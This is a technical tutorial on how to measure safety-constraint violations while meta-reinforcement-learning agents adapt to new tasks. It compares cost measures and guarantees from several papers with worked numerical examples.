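# How to measure constraint violations during adaptation in safe meta-reinforcement learning experiments

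## What a safe meta-reinforcement learning experiment consists of

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm starts from scratch on every problem and may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to solve it. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent first learns how to learn by practising on many related problems, so that it can then solve a new problem of the same kind in only a handful of attempts. In safe meta-reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some harm, such as collisions, below a stated limit while it learns the new problem.

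*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023; published in 2025 as *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*) illustrates meta-reinforcement learning with a robot chef. Kitchens differ in layout and appliances, so the robot has to learn each owner's kitchen after it arrives. It can practise beforehand in many training kitchens, in simulation or under supervision, but any damage it does while adapting to the new kitchen happens in somebody's home. An experiment meant to show that such a robot is safe therefore has to record what happens during adaptation as well as after it.

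### Tasks, costs and limits

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each available action in each state of the environment. An *episode* is one run of the policy from a starting state for T steps, after which the environment resets. At every step the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. In safe reinforcement learning it also receives a *cost*, a number that measures harm. For example, a designer might set the cost to 1 for each step in which a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, so that an episode's total cost is the number of steps spent in contact. The *cost limit*, d, is the largest cost the constraint allows, per episode unless stated otherwise.

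Most studies put these pieces together as a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the distribution of starting states, the reward function, the cost function and the limit. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

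where r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and 𝔼 is the expected value, the average over the chance element in both the policy and the environment. The constraint thus binds the average episode and leaves single episodes free to exceed d. If d is 10 and a policy's episodes cost 0 half the time and 20 the other half, the policy satisfies the constraint. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, consider this a poor fit for many real applications. They work instead with a state-wise constraint, which the agent must meet at every state it visits.

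Notation differs between papers, so it should be checked before comparing them. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the limit as δ and call it a safety budget. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, reverse the sign and require the constraint value to be at least zero, so a larger number is safer. They also use discounting, so later steps count less in the total. In the wider meta-learning literature, "CMDP" can also stand for a contextual Markov decision process, which need not have any constraint.

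### Meta-training and meta-test

In safe meta-reinforcement learning, each *task* is one CMDP with its own dynamics, reward, cost and limit. The tasks in an experiment usually share their states and actions and differ in a few details. For example, Li and colleagues have a simulated running robot track a target speed, which they draw uniformly between 0 and 3 for each task, while a safety constraint caps the speed at 1.5 in every task. In about half of the tasks, the target is above the cap, so the reward conflicts with the constraint. The robot does not receive the target speed as an input and has to infer it from the rewards. Kwon and colleagues instead hide the position of a goal and of obstacles in a grid world, or the speed above which a running robot incurs cost.

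The *task distribution* gives the probability of each task. In a simulator, an experimenter might create tasks by drawing the friction of a surface or the damping of a joint from a chosen range. An experiment's results about adaptation strictly apply only to tasks from the distribution used for testing.

*Meta-training* is the phase in which the agent learns from many training tasks how to adapt. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to one task by interacting with it over several episodes and changing its behaviour based on what happens. The outer loop samples tasks, runs the inner loop on each, and adjusts the inner loop so that it produces better policies. At *meta-test*, the outer loop stops, and the agent uses the trained inner loop to adapt to a task it did not train on.

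For reward alone, Beck and colleagues write the aim of meta-training as the expected sum of returns over episodes K to H of each run on a task, where the return is the total reward of an episode. The episodes before K are free exploration, and their returns do not enter the objective. This suits applications in which only the final policy has to be good, and Beck and colleagues note that it encourages the agent to take more risks early on. A collision in an exploration episode is still a collision, however. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly put a constraint on every one of the K test episodes (K being their symbol for the total number):

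$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big] \le d \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Here θ stands for the parameters that meta-training sets, G for the return of episode k, and G with subscript c for the episode's total cost. In a matching definition, Ni and Kamgarpour say that an algorithm that produces a series of policies achieves *safe exploration* if every policy it runs on the test task satisfies the constraint.

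Safety throughout adaptation is a stronger property than safety of the final policy, and published guarantees differ in which of the two they cover. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the method in Cho and Sun's (2023) *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* has a guarantee for the adapted policy but does not address safe exploration at meta-test. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, aim to keep all the intermediate policies safe too, which they call anytime safety. Ni and Kamgarpour read their guarantee as assuming that the test task is known.

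### Two ways of adapting

Gradient-based adaptation changes the parameters of the policy. The standard example is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), whose meta-training produces a starting policy with parameters φ₀. On a new task, the agent runs this policy for one or more episodes, estimates from the data in which direction the return J rises fastest, and takes a step of size α in that direction:

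$$\phi_1 = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla_{\phi_0} \hat{J}(\phi_0).$$

The agent can then run the new policy, collect more data and update again. Meta-training tunes the initial parameters φ₀ so that the policy performs well after the update. In the simplest version, one episode provides the data for the update and a second is used to score the updated policy.

Plain MAML has no term for cost. Cho and Sun replace its gradient step with constrained policy optimization, an existing algorithm that improves reward subject to a cost constraint. Xu and Zhu derive a closed-form update for the same purpose. They also require the starting policy to stay within the limit, plus a chosen slack, on every task in the distribution, because no adaptation step can make the first episodes on a new task safe. The starting policy runs those episodes before the agent has any data from the task.

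In context-based adaptation, the parameters stay fixed at meta-test, and the agent's behaviour changes because the policy receives, along with the current state, a record or summary of the states, actions, rewards and (in the safe versions) costs so far. PEARL and VariBAD, two widely used methods of this family, summarise the record as a probability distribution over a hidden variable that represents the task. PEARL samples a value from the distribution and acts as if that were the task. VariBAD passes the distribution's mean and variance to the policy, so the policy can account for uncertainty in the estimate. VariBAD's meta-training shapes the hidden variable by training it to be predictive of rewards and next states. Other methods feed the history to a recurrent network or a transformer without explicitly estimating the task. Research on this last group is often called in-context reinforcement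 learning.

The mistakes a method makes during adaptation depend partly on whether it is gradient-based or context-based. In an example from Beck and colleagues, a gradient-based agent may touch a hot stove several times while it collects enough data for one update, whereas a context-based agent, which conditions on its history, can learn during meta-training never to touch a hot surface twice. This advantage depends on the task being similar to those in meta-training. A context-based agent that never encountered a stove in training is unlikely to learn to cook on one, while a gradient-based agent still could, given enough data.

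Meta-test cost curves from the two families can't be compared point by point, because their horizontal axes use different units. Xu and Zhu plot cost against adaptation steps, while Kwon and colleagues plot it against episodes. Suppose a gradient-based method collects 20 episodes before each of 5 updates, and a context-based method adapts over 5 episodes. Both curves have five points, but the gradient-based agent has run 100 episodes on the new task and the context-based agent has run 5. At an average cost of 3 per episode, their total costs are 300 and 15.

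### One experiment from start to finish

In one example, a wheeled robot has to find a goal in a room with obstacles it cannot see. Each step in contact with an obstacle has a cost of 1, and the limit on total cost is 10 per episode.

1. The experimenter defines the task distribution, here a way of placing goals and obstacles, and divides the sampled rooms into training and test tasks. The robot has not moved yet, so there is no cost.

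2. The agent meta-trains on the training rooms. It incurs cost in nearly every room, often a great deal, because it starts out with no skill at all. In some designs another agent pays first: Kwon and colleagues train their model on the recorded histories of a teacher, which ran into the hazards on its behalf. Experimenters usually also tune settings in this phase, and the trial runs for that incur cost as well.

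3. The experimenter draws a test room and puts the agent back to its meta-trained state. A gradient-based agent returns to its starting parameters and a context-based agent begins with an empty history. Kwon and colleagues keep the history across the episodes of one test run and clear it between runs. This step is free of cost, but an experimenter who skips it lets the agent carry knowledge from one test task to the next.

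4. The agent adapts. Cost can arise at every step of every episode, including the first, in which the agent knows nothing about the room except what meta-training has taught it about rooms in general. The number of episodes is up to the experimenter: Kwon and colleagues allow 50 in their grid world, 20 in navigation and 10 in running. All interaction from the first episode until learning on the task stops is the *adaptation period*.

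5. The algorithm hands over a policy, the *returned policy*. In gradient-based methods this is usually the policy with the latest parameters. Li and colleagues let the agent draw a fresh value of the hidden task variable once it has collected enough experience, and deploy it with that. Ni and Kamgarpour return a mixture of all the policies that ran during the test, from which the user draws one at random and keeps to it.

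6. The experimenter may run the returned policy for some further episodes to measure how good it is. These incur cost too, though after the adaptation period has ended. Not every protocol has this stage. Kwon and colleagues take the mean return of the last three adaptation episodes as the final return, so the same episodes serve as learning and as examination.

7. The experimenter repeats steps 3 to 6 on the other test tasks, and repeats the whole procedure with new random seeds, since both training and testing involve chance.

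Cost therefore arises in steps 2, 4 and 6, and constraint violations during adaptation occur in step 4. The usual reason for leaving out step 2, given by Ni and Kamgarpour, is that meta-training takes place in a simulator, where violations are permissible, while the test phase takes place in the real world, where they are not. A simulator also lets the algorithm query any action in any state, while on the test task the agent must reach a state and take an action there to learn what it does. If meta-training uses real machines, the usual reason no longer applies, and the cost of meta-training should be reported separately.

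Published curves labelled "meta-test" do not always show step 4. Li and colleagues plot return and violations at meta-test against the progress of meta-training, so each point is a complete test of the agent at one stage of its training. A falling violation curve in such a plot means that the agents get safer as meta-training goes on. Showing how violations change from the first adaptation episode to the last requires a plot with adaptation progress on the horizontal axis.

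Suppose the wheeled robot adapts for five episodes in one test room, with costs of 24, 15, 9, 7 and 6, and the returned policy then averages a cost of 6. An experimenter who evaluates only the returned policy reports that the robot stays 4 below its limit of 10. Another, who averages the five adaptation episodes, reports a cost of 12.2, which breaches the limit. Both calculations are correct, but they cover different episodes. Which episodes to count is one of four choices that determine what a safety figure means.

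Before choosing episodes, the experimenter has to decide what counts as a violation, which could be an episode whose total cost exceeds the limit or any single step of contact. If the size of the breach matters, the experimenter can let episodes below the limit offset those above it (the signed excess) or count only the amounts above the limit (the positive excess). The experimenter can then average the results across test rooms or use the worst room's result. The last choice is how to split the training and test tasks in step 1. If the test rooms closely resemble the training rooms, the robot may hardly need to adapt, and the experimenter can infer little from a low cost in step 4 about a different kind of room.

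## Decide what counts as a violation

A safety constraint can apply to a policy, an episode or a single time step, and a robot may satisfy it at one level while violating it at another. If a robot touches obstacles for 8 steps in every episode, its policy stays within a limit of 10 contact steps per episode, yet no episode is free of contact. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the robot touches an obstacle. The experimenter should choose the level before collecting data, because afterwards it is easy to pick a measure that makes a favoured method look safe.

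The formulas below number the steps of an episode from 0 to T − 1. An *unsafe step* is one in which the agent is in a state from S_unsafe, a set the experimenter defines in advance.

### Five measures

The most common constraint limits a policy's *expected discounted cost*. Discounting multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, so later costs count for less. A policy π violates the constraint if

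$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big] > d.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this form is popular because it resembles the usual objective for reward. An algorithm can add the two, with a weight on the cost, and optimise the sum by standard methods. Costs late in a long episode barely affect the measure, and like any average it hides how the cost is spread over episodes.

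The *undiscounted episode cost* is the plain sum of the costs in an episode. An experimenter can compare either its expected value or its value in one particular episode with the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t\Big] > d \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t > d.$$

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) constrain the expected cost. They can't observe it directly, so after each learning episode they estimate it by running the current policy in separate evaluation episodes and averaging the costs. To do the same at meta-test, an experimenter has to freeze the agent at each stage of adaptation (with its history, if it is context-based) and run extra episodes in a copy of the test task. Without these episodes, a single cost, whether 6 or 14 against a limit of 10, does not show whether the policy satisfied an expected-cost constraint.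 The share of adaptation episodes with costs above d is still worth reporting, but it does not measure expected cost.

Averaging costs over larger units hides more violations. *CSPO* (2026), a study of ordinary safe reinforcement learning, counts violations per training epoch and treats an epoch as safe if its average episode cost is within the limit. If nine episodes in an epoch cost 4 each and a tenth costs 60, the average is 9.6, so the epoch would count as safe at a limit of 10.

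The *number of unsafe steps* in an episode is

$$N = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}[s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}],$$

where the bold 1 stands for one if the condition in brackets is true and zero otherwise. It equals the undiscounted cost if every unsafe step costs 1, and Li and colleagues use it in their experiments. A count leaves out severity. In one of the experiments by Vignola and colleagues, the cost is the kinetic energy that a robot loses in collisions, so a crash costs more than a touch, whereas a count can give both the same value.

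A total count also doesn't show when the unsafe steps happen. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents whose environment changes while they operate. It reports the highest violation rate in any window of 1,000 steps, the rate in the first 1,000 steps after a change, and the rate between steps 3,000 and 5,000 after it. If an agent takes 100 unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after a change and none in the next 4,000, its overall rate is 2%, but its early rate is 10%. The start of a new test task is also such a change, so the early rate is useful at meta-test too, provided the window is short enough to fit the adaptation period.

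The *probability that an episode contains any unsafe step* treats an episode with one such step and an episode with a hundred alike. A constraint on it, which the literature calls a joint chance constraint, is broken if

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(N \ge 1) > \delta,$$

where δ is the largest acceptable probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many requirements in robotics naturally take this form, for example that a robot should rarely collide with anything during an episode. The probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, since every episode that contributes to it has at least one. An average of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most 10% of episodes contain any. The reverse does not hold, because the few bad episodes may be very bad.

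Lastly, the *time to first violation* is

$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}\},$$

with τ infinite if the agent never enters an unsafe state. Li and colleagues build their theory on the probability that τ is infinite. The measure ignores everything after the first unsafe step, including whether the agent recovers. Its average is also treacherous, because episodes without a violation have no finite value to average. Suppose one agent violates the constraint in 1 episode out of 100, at step 5, and another in every episode, at step 200. Averaged over the episodes with a violation, the second agent's time is 40 times longer, though it is clearly the more dangerous of the two. A plot of the share of episodes still free of violations at each step avoids this problem.

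If the constraint limits an episode's total cost, the first violation occurs when the running total passes the limit d. Wachi and colleagues show that such a constraint is equivalent to requiring that the cost at each step not exceed what remains of the limit. *CSPO* also measures the *time to safety*, from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. In the previous section's five-episode run, with costs of 24, 15, 9, 7 and 6 and a limit of 10, the time to safety is two episodes.

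Three invented policies illustrate how much the choice matters. Episodes last 400 steps, each step of contact costs 1, the limit is 10 and γ is 0.99. Policy A touches an obstacle during the first 8 steps of every episode. Policy B touches one for 50 steps in every episode, starting at step 300. Policy C touches one for 90 steps, starting at step 100, but only in one episode out of ten.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
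|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted cost | 7.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Expected undiscounted cost, here also the expected number of unsafe steps | 8 | 50 | 9 |
| Episodes that cost more than 10 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| First unsafe step | 0 | 300 | 100, in one episode out of ten |

All three policies satisfy the discounted constraint, and B does so by the widest margin, although it has by far the most contact. A is slightly better than C if a contact only scratches the paint, but C is much better if any contact may injure somebody, despite its long collisions.

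### Discounted limits and undiscounted results

Policy B has such a low discounted cost because a unit of cost at step 300 is multiplied by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, and later costs count for even less. Even a robot that stayed in contact forever from step 300 would have an expected discounted cost of 4.9, so a discounted limit of 10 places no restriction on what happens after that step. If an algorithm trains with this limit but the experimenter plots undiscounted episode cost, policy B meets the constraint used in training and exceeds the reported one fivefold.

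Algorithms train on discounted cost partly because many of them learn poorly without discounting. *SaFormer* (2023), a study of learning from fixed datasets, compares several methods under a discounted limit of 400 and an undiscounted limit of 4,300. Under the undiscounted limit, all the baseline methods fail to satisfy the constraint. The study attributes two of these failures to the instability of Q-learning, the technique underlying both methods, when γ is 1. The two limits are not directly comparable, so these results do not isolate the effect of discounting, but they show that success under one kind of limit is poor evidence of success under the other.

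Discounting also has a more principled defence. If an episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, it reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the expected discounted cost equals the expected undiscounted cost of an episode of random length. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses a related identity, which writes a discounted value as a weighted average of undiscounted totals over all possible lengths. Li and colleagues apply the idea to the first violation, so their discounted safety value is the probability that the agent stays safe until the random end. At γ = 0.99, the average length is 100 steps. The discounted measure therefore suits a robot whose real jobs end at random after about 100 steps, but is a bad measure for jobs that last 1,000.

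Converting an undiscounted limit to a discounted one helps only if the timing of costs is known. Over 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the discount weights add up to about 100, compared with 1,000 without discounting. If cost is spread evenly over the episode, an undiscounted limit of 10 therefore corresponds to a discounted limit of 1. But a policy that incurs all its cost after step 300 could reach an undiscounted cost of over 20 and still meet the discounted limit.

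The conversion gives a stricter limit if the aim is to cap the probability of any unsafe step. In an episode that ends with step 300, an unsafe step adds at least 0.049 to the discounted count, whenever it happens. To guarantee that at most 5% of episodes contain one, the discounted limit would have to be 0.05 × 0.049, or about 0.0025. Mestres and colleagues find that a constraint on a suitably chosen cost can imply the probability constraint, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

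Another remedy is to apply the discounted constraint at every state the agent visits, not only the first. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a limit of 0.1 on the expected discounted cost from each state onwards. A cost of 1 that is certain to arise k steps ahead adds γᵏ to this quantity, so at γ = 0.99 it is enough to break the limit up to 229 steps in advance. A contact at step 300 would not break the constraint at the start of the episode, but would break it from step 71.

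Readers should therefore check that the cost constrained in training and the cost reported in the results use the same discount factor (often different from the one for reward), limit, and episode length. If they differ, the algorithm may have solved its training problem even when the reported cost is above the limit, and the robot may have caused considerable harm even when the discounted cost is below it. An experimenter who has to train with discounting can plot both costs, each with its own limit.

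### What Ni and Kamgarpour guarantee

Ni and Kamgarpour offer one of the strongest guarantees for the adaptation period. They call exploration safe if every policy the agent runs on the test task is *feasible*, meaning it satisfies the constraint in expectation. Because the constraint only has to hold in expectation, this definition doesn't limit the cost of any one episode or step.

In meta-training, the algorithm samples tasks until it has a set that represents most of the task distribution. For each task in the set, it stores a nearly optimal policy and the reward and constraint values that this policy should achieve. It also learns one safe policy that is feasible in all of these tasks with some margin. This assumes that such a policy exists for the whole family of tasks. In autonomous driving, for instance, there would have to be a way of driving that avoids collisions everywhere.

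At meta-test, the agent begins with the safe policy alone. The algorithm then picks the stored policy with the highest predicted reward as a candidate and mixes it with the safe policy. At the start of each episode, the agent randomly draws one of the two policies according to their weights and follows it until the episode ends. After each episode, the algorithm compares the average reward and constraint value so far with the predictions for the mixture. If they differ too much, it discards the candidate and tries the next one. If they agree for long enough, it raises the candidate's weight, which eventually comes close to 1. By the theorem, with high probability, every mixture along the way is feasible.

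Take a safe policy with an expected cost of 0.5, a candidate with an expected cost of 5.5, and a limit of 1.5. A weight of 0.2 on the candidate gives

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 5.5 = 1.5,$$

which meets the limit exactly. Yet in one episode out of five, the agent runs a policy whose expected cost is 5.5, almost four times the limit. An experimenter who evaluates the mixture records no violation, while one who evaluates the policy that the agent actually drew in each episode records a violation rate of 20%. In ten episodes, the chance that the agent runs the candidate at least once is 89%.

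The algorithm limits this risk by starting with a small weight on the candidate policy. With γ = 0.9 and a safe policy that satisfies the constraint by a margin of 1, the first weight after zero is about 1/21, ignoring small corrections for estimation error. At that weight, the mixture would be feasible even if the candidate had the worst possible constraint value. But the guarantee therefore allows the agent to run a thoroughly unsafe policy in about one episode out of 21.

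"With high probability" refers to the chance that all the policies are feasible in expectation, so the costs of individual episodes can still vary. Vignola and colleagues make the same distinction about their own theorem, but less technical descriptions tend to omit it. In a summary for lay readers, Ni and Kamgarpour write of ensuring that "safety is never violated during learning", and their slides describe safe exploration as "no constraint violation during interaction with the test task". Both phrases are true of the constraint as Ni and Kamgarpour define it, but a reader could easily take them to mean that no unsafe step occurs.

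The experiment takes place in a 7 by 7 grid. The agent has to reach a goal, where it collects a reward of 10 per step, and it incurs a cost of 10 when it enters an unsafe cell. Ni and Kamgarpour reverse the sign of the constraint in their theory but not in the experiment, where they require an expected discounted cost of at most 1.5, with γ = 0.9. Tasks differ only in their noise level i. The agent moves as intended with probability 1 − i and otherwise in a random direction. With little noise, the best route runs straight to the goal between two columns that contain unsafe cells, but with more noise, a detour along the edge of the grid is better. The noise level comes from a Gaussian distribution written N(0.3, 0.03) and truncated to the range from 0 to 0.5, which gives a narrow range of tasks if 0.03 is the standard deviation.

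With these numbers, a policy can enter unsafe cells fairly often and still be feasible. Entering an unsafe cell once at step 5 has a discounted cost of 5.9, so a policy could do this in a quarter of its episodes and remain feasible. A policy that entered an unsafe cell exactly once in every episode, at step 19, would have a discounted cost of 1.35 and would also be feasible. If violations were counted as episodes with any unsafe step, the first policy would have a violation rate of about 25% and the second a rate of 100%.

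Ni and Kamgarpour test four methods on 10 sampled tasks: their own, Xu and Zhu's, and two that learn without meta-training. All four start from the same safe policy, which is the best policy for the highest noise level, 0.5, and is therefore feasible at every lower level. An agent could satisfy the constraint in every test task by never changing this policy, so the hard part is improving on it safely. Ni and Kamgarpour report that all four explore safely and that their method loses about half as much reward during the test as the best of the others.

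The evidence for safety is a plot of constraint values averaged over 10 runs, each with a different task, but the theorem applies to each test task separately. The average cannot confirm that every task stays within the limit. For example, nine tasks with a constraint value of 1.2 and one with a value of 4.0 average 1.48, just under the limit. Plotting the ten curves separately would have tested the theorem more closely.

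The printed algorithm also has this kind of mismatch. It sums rewards and constraint values without the discount factor, then compares the totals with discounted predictions. This is probably a notation error, since the proof uses the totals as estimates of the discounted values, but a reimplementation should include the discount factor.

### Average cost or safety at every step

A defender of the mixture policy can reply that expected cost is what matters if costs add up and no single episode is a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues think a limit on total cost is suitable for energy consumption or the overuse of resources. If the cost in the example is wear on a motor, the owner has no reason to care which episodes cause it. Over 1,000 episodes with the mixture above, the owner should expect a total cost of 1,500, and the random choice between the two policies would usually change that total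 by less than 10%.

This reply is weaker for adaptation, which may last only ten episodes. The limit then allows an expected total of 15, but in about a third of test runs the agent draws the candidate at least three times, which raises the expected total to 20 or more. The average is right over many robots or tasks, but the total for any one robot may be quite different.

The sum within an episode and the average over episodes also need separate justifications. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative constraints with an electric car, whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. Energy use adds up within a trip, which justifies the sum, but averaging over trips can hide a violation. A car that uses half its charge on one trip cannot use one and a half times its charge on the next, even though the average would be within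 the limit. The right measure is the share of trips whose total exceeds the limit, and a strict constraint would require that share to be zero.

If a single unsafe step can be a disaster, the case for a state-wise constraint is strong. Zhang and colleagues call constraints at every step indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage. *SB-TRPO* (2025) requires that the agent never enter an unsafe state. It argues that a positive cost limit confuses the safety requirement with a setting of the algorithm, and it sets the limit to zero. Because costs can't be negative, a policy with zero expected discounted cost has no costly steps, not even late ones. If every unsafe step has a positive cost, the five measures then agree on which policies are safe, and the problems with discounting and averaging disappear.

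Zero is hard to reach, though. Zhang and colleagues observe that with an episode limit close to zero, agents often stop improving or exceed the limit anyway. *SB-TRPO* also applies its requirement only to the policy after training, and assumes that violations during training are harmless. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent that adapts to an unknown task in the real world. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a looser requirement, that the whole episode stay safe with high probability. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually reduce reward, and they base the choice of constraint on how much safety the application requires.

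A constraint that applies at every step can still be a constraint on an average. One form in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits the expected cost at each step. If that limit is 0.01 and every contact costs 1, the robot is allowed a 1% chance of contact at each step. If the chance is 1% at every step and independent between steps, about 95% of 300-step episodes will contain a contact. Experimenters who describe a constraint as state-wise should therefore specify whether it limits the probability for each step or for the whole episode.

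For catastrophic harm, even a probability per episode can understate the risk. Suppose the safe policy in a mixture causes a crash in 1% of episodes and the candidate in 60%. With a weight of 0.2 on the candidate, the chance of a crash is 12.8% per episode, but about 75% over ten episodes if the robot could continue after each crash. The person whose kitchen the robot is learning will care about the second figure. When a single violation is unacceptable, the main result should be the share of test runs with at least one unsafe step between the first episode and the end of adaptation.

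It is easy to keep the other measures available. If the experimenter records the cost of every step and whether the state was unsafe, anyone can later compute discounted and undiscounted costs, violation counts and first-violation times, which average episode costs alone would not allow.

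## Record cost over the whole adaptation period

An agent can commit all its constraint violations before it reaches its final policy. Measuring safety during adaptation therefore requires logging the cost of every episode on the test task and summarising those costs so that low-cost episodes don't obscure high-cost ones.

### Which episodes to count

The *starting policy* runs before any adaptation, so its cost depends only on meta-training. A gradient-based agent may run it for many episodes before the first update. For a context-based agent, the comparable period is the first episode, when the history is still short.

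In *exploration episodes*, the agent gathers information instead of trying to do the task well. These episodes can incur more cost than any policy the agent uses later. Li and colleagues, for example, make the reward-seeking policy choose its actions partly at random to encourage exploration. Evaluation code often turns such randomness off, so an experimenter who measures cost only with that code is measuring an agent that acts less randomly than the one that adapted.

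*Intermediate policies* are the versions of the policy between the first update and the last. They may not get steadily safer, because an update based on a few noisy episodes can make a policy less safe.

There is good reason to care most about the policy returned at the end of adaptation. If a robot adapts for 8 episodes and then works for 10,000, even a tiny constraint violation per episode in the second phase can outweigh all the violations in the first. This is a reason to report both phases, because results from one cannot replace results from the other. *Constrained MAML*, the method in *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024), is designed to be safe during meta-training, in the starting parameters, and during fine-tuning on the new task. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other two.

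The log should cover every episode from the agent's reset to the end of learning, including those whose data the algorithm later discards and those that a supervisor cuts short. The experimenter should also fix the length of the adaptation period before the test, so that they aren't tempted to choose the stopping point that gives the best figures.

### Summaries of a cost record

Let C_k be the cost of episode k, K the number of episodes in the adaptation period and d the limit per episode. The *signed excess* of an episode is C_k − d, which is negative if the agent stays under the limit. The *positive excess* replaces negative values by zero:

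$$[C_k - d]_+ = \max(C_k - d,\ 0).$$

The *cumulative excess* is the sum of positive excess over the adaptation period, and the *peak excess* is its largest value in any one episode:

$$\text{cumulative excess} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}[C_k-d]_+, \qquad \text{peak excess} = \max_{k}\,[C_k-d]_+.$$

The *cost rate* is the total cost divided by the total number of time steps.

Suppose a robot with a cost limit of 10 per episode adapts over eight episodes of 400 steps each, with costs of 28, 22, 16, 12, 9, 8, 7 and 6. The first four episodes exceed the limit by 18, 12, 6 and 2, for a cumulative excess of 38. Suppose the robot then runs for twelve more episodes, each with a cost of 6.

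| Measure | After 8 episodes | After 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the last episode | 6 | 6 |
| Mean cost per episode | 13.5 | 9 |
| Summed signed excess | 28 | −20 |
| Cumulative excess | 38 | 38 |
| Peak excess | 18 | 18 |
| Episodes above the limit | 4 of 8 | 4 of 20 |
| Cost rate (the limit corresponds to 0.025) | 0.034 | 0.0225 |

The last episode is within the limit in both cases. The mean is above the limit after eight episodes, exactly at it after fifteen, and well below it after twenty, although the extra episodes did not prevent any contacts. Only the cumulative and peak excess stay the same. Dividing the cumulative excess by the number of episodes would make it fall too, from 4.75 after eight episodes to 1.9 after twenty.

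Cumulative excess does not show whether the excess came from one episode or several. One episode with a cost of 48 and seven at the limit would also give 38, which is a much worse record if a single severe episode could break the robot. The peak excess separates the two cases (38 against 18). Neither measure distinguishes an agent whose cost is always 10 from one whose cost is always 1, because both have an excess of zero, so the mean cost is still worth reporting.

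The cost rate has been used in safe-learning experiments for longer than the other measures. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym, reported each agent's cost rate over the whole of training alongside its average return and average episode cost, because two agents can end up equally safe after doing very different amounts of harm during training. At meta-test, the same calculation applies to the adaptation period. The cost rate is useful when episodes differ in length. If a crash with a cost of 1 ends an episode after 20 steps, the episode's cost is far below the limit of 10, but its cost rate is 0.05, twice the rate that the limit allows. However, the cost rate is an average, so it falls as the agent adds safe steps, just like the mean.

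The experimenter must also choose whether to calculate the excess from observed or expected costs. A policy whose episodes cost 0 or 20 with equal probability has no excess in expected cost at a limit of 10. Yet over eight episodes, its observed costs would give a cumulative excess of 40 on average, slightly more than in the trace above. If the limit applies to every episode, the observed figure is the right one. If it applies to expected cost, the experimenter should first estimate each policy's expected cost from separate evaluation episodes, and only then subtract the limit and take the positive part.

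That estimate needs a fair number of episodes, because noise that pushes the measured cost above the limit adds to the excess, while noise in the other direction can't bring it below zero. For a policy exactly at the limit, with normally distributed episode costs and a standard deviation of 10, a single evaluation episode gives an excess of about 4 on average. Averaging the costs of 25 episodes before computing the excess reduces this to about 0.8.

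### How safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

The summed signed excess is K times the difference between the mean cost and the limit, so it is negative whenever the mean is below the limit. In the twenty-episode record, the sixteen safe episodes contribute −58, which more than cancels the 38 from the four unsafe ones.

Theorists met this problem in the study of *regret*, which is the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. In a CMDP, they track a second total for violations. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set two versions of it side by side. With J_c(π_k) as the expected cost of the policy in episode k, and a single constraint, they are

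$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+ \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

The sum on the left is always at least as large as the signed sum on the right, so a bound on the left sum also bounds the signed sum, but not the other way round. The signed sum allows what Efroni and colleagues call "error cancellations".

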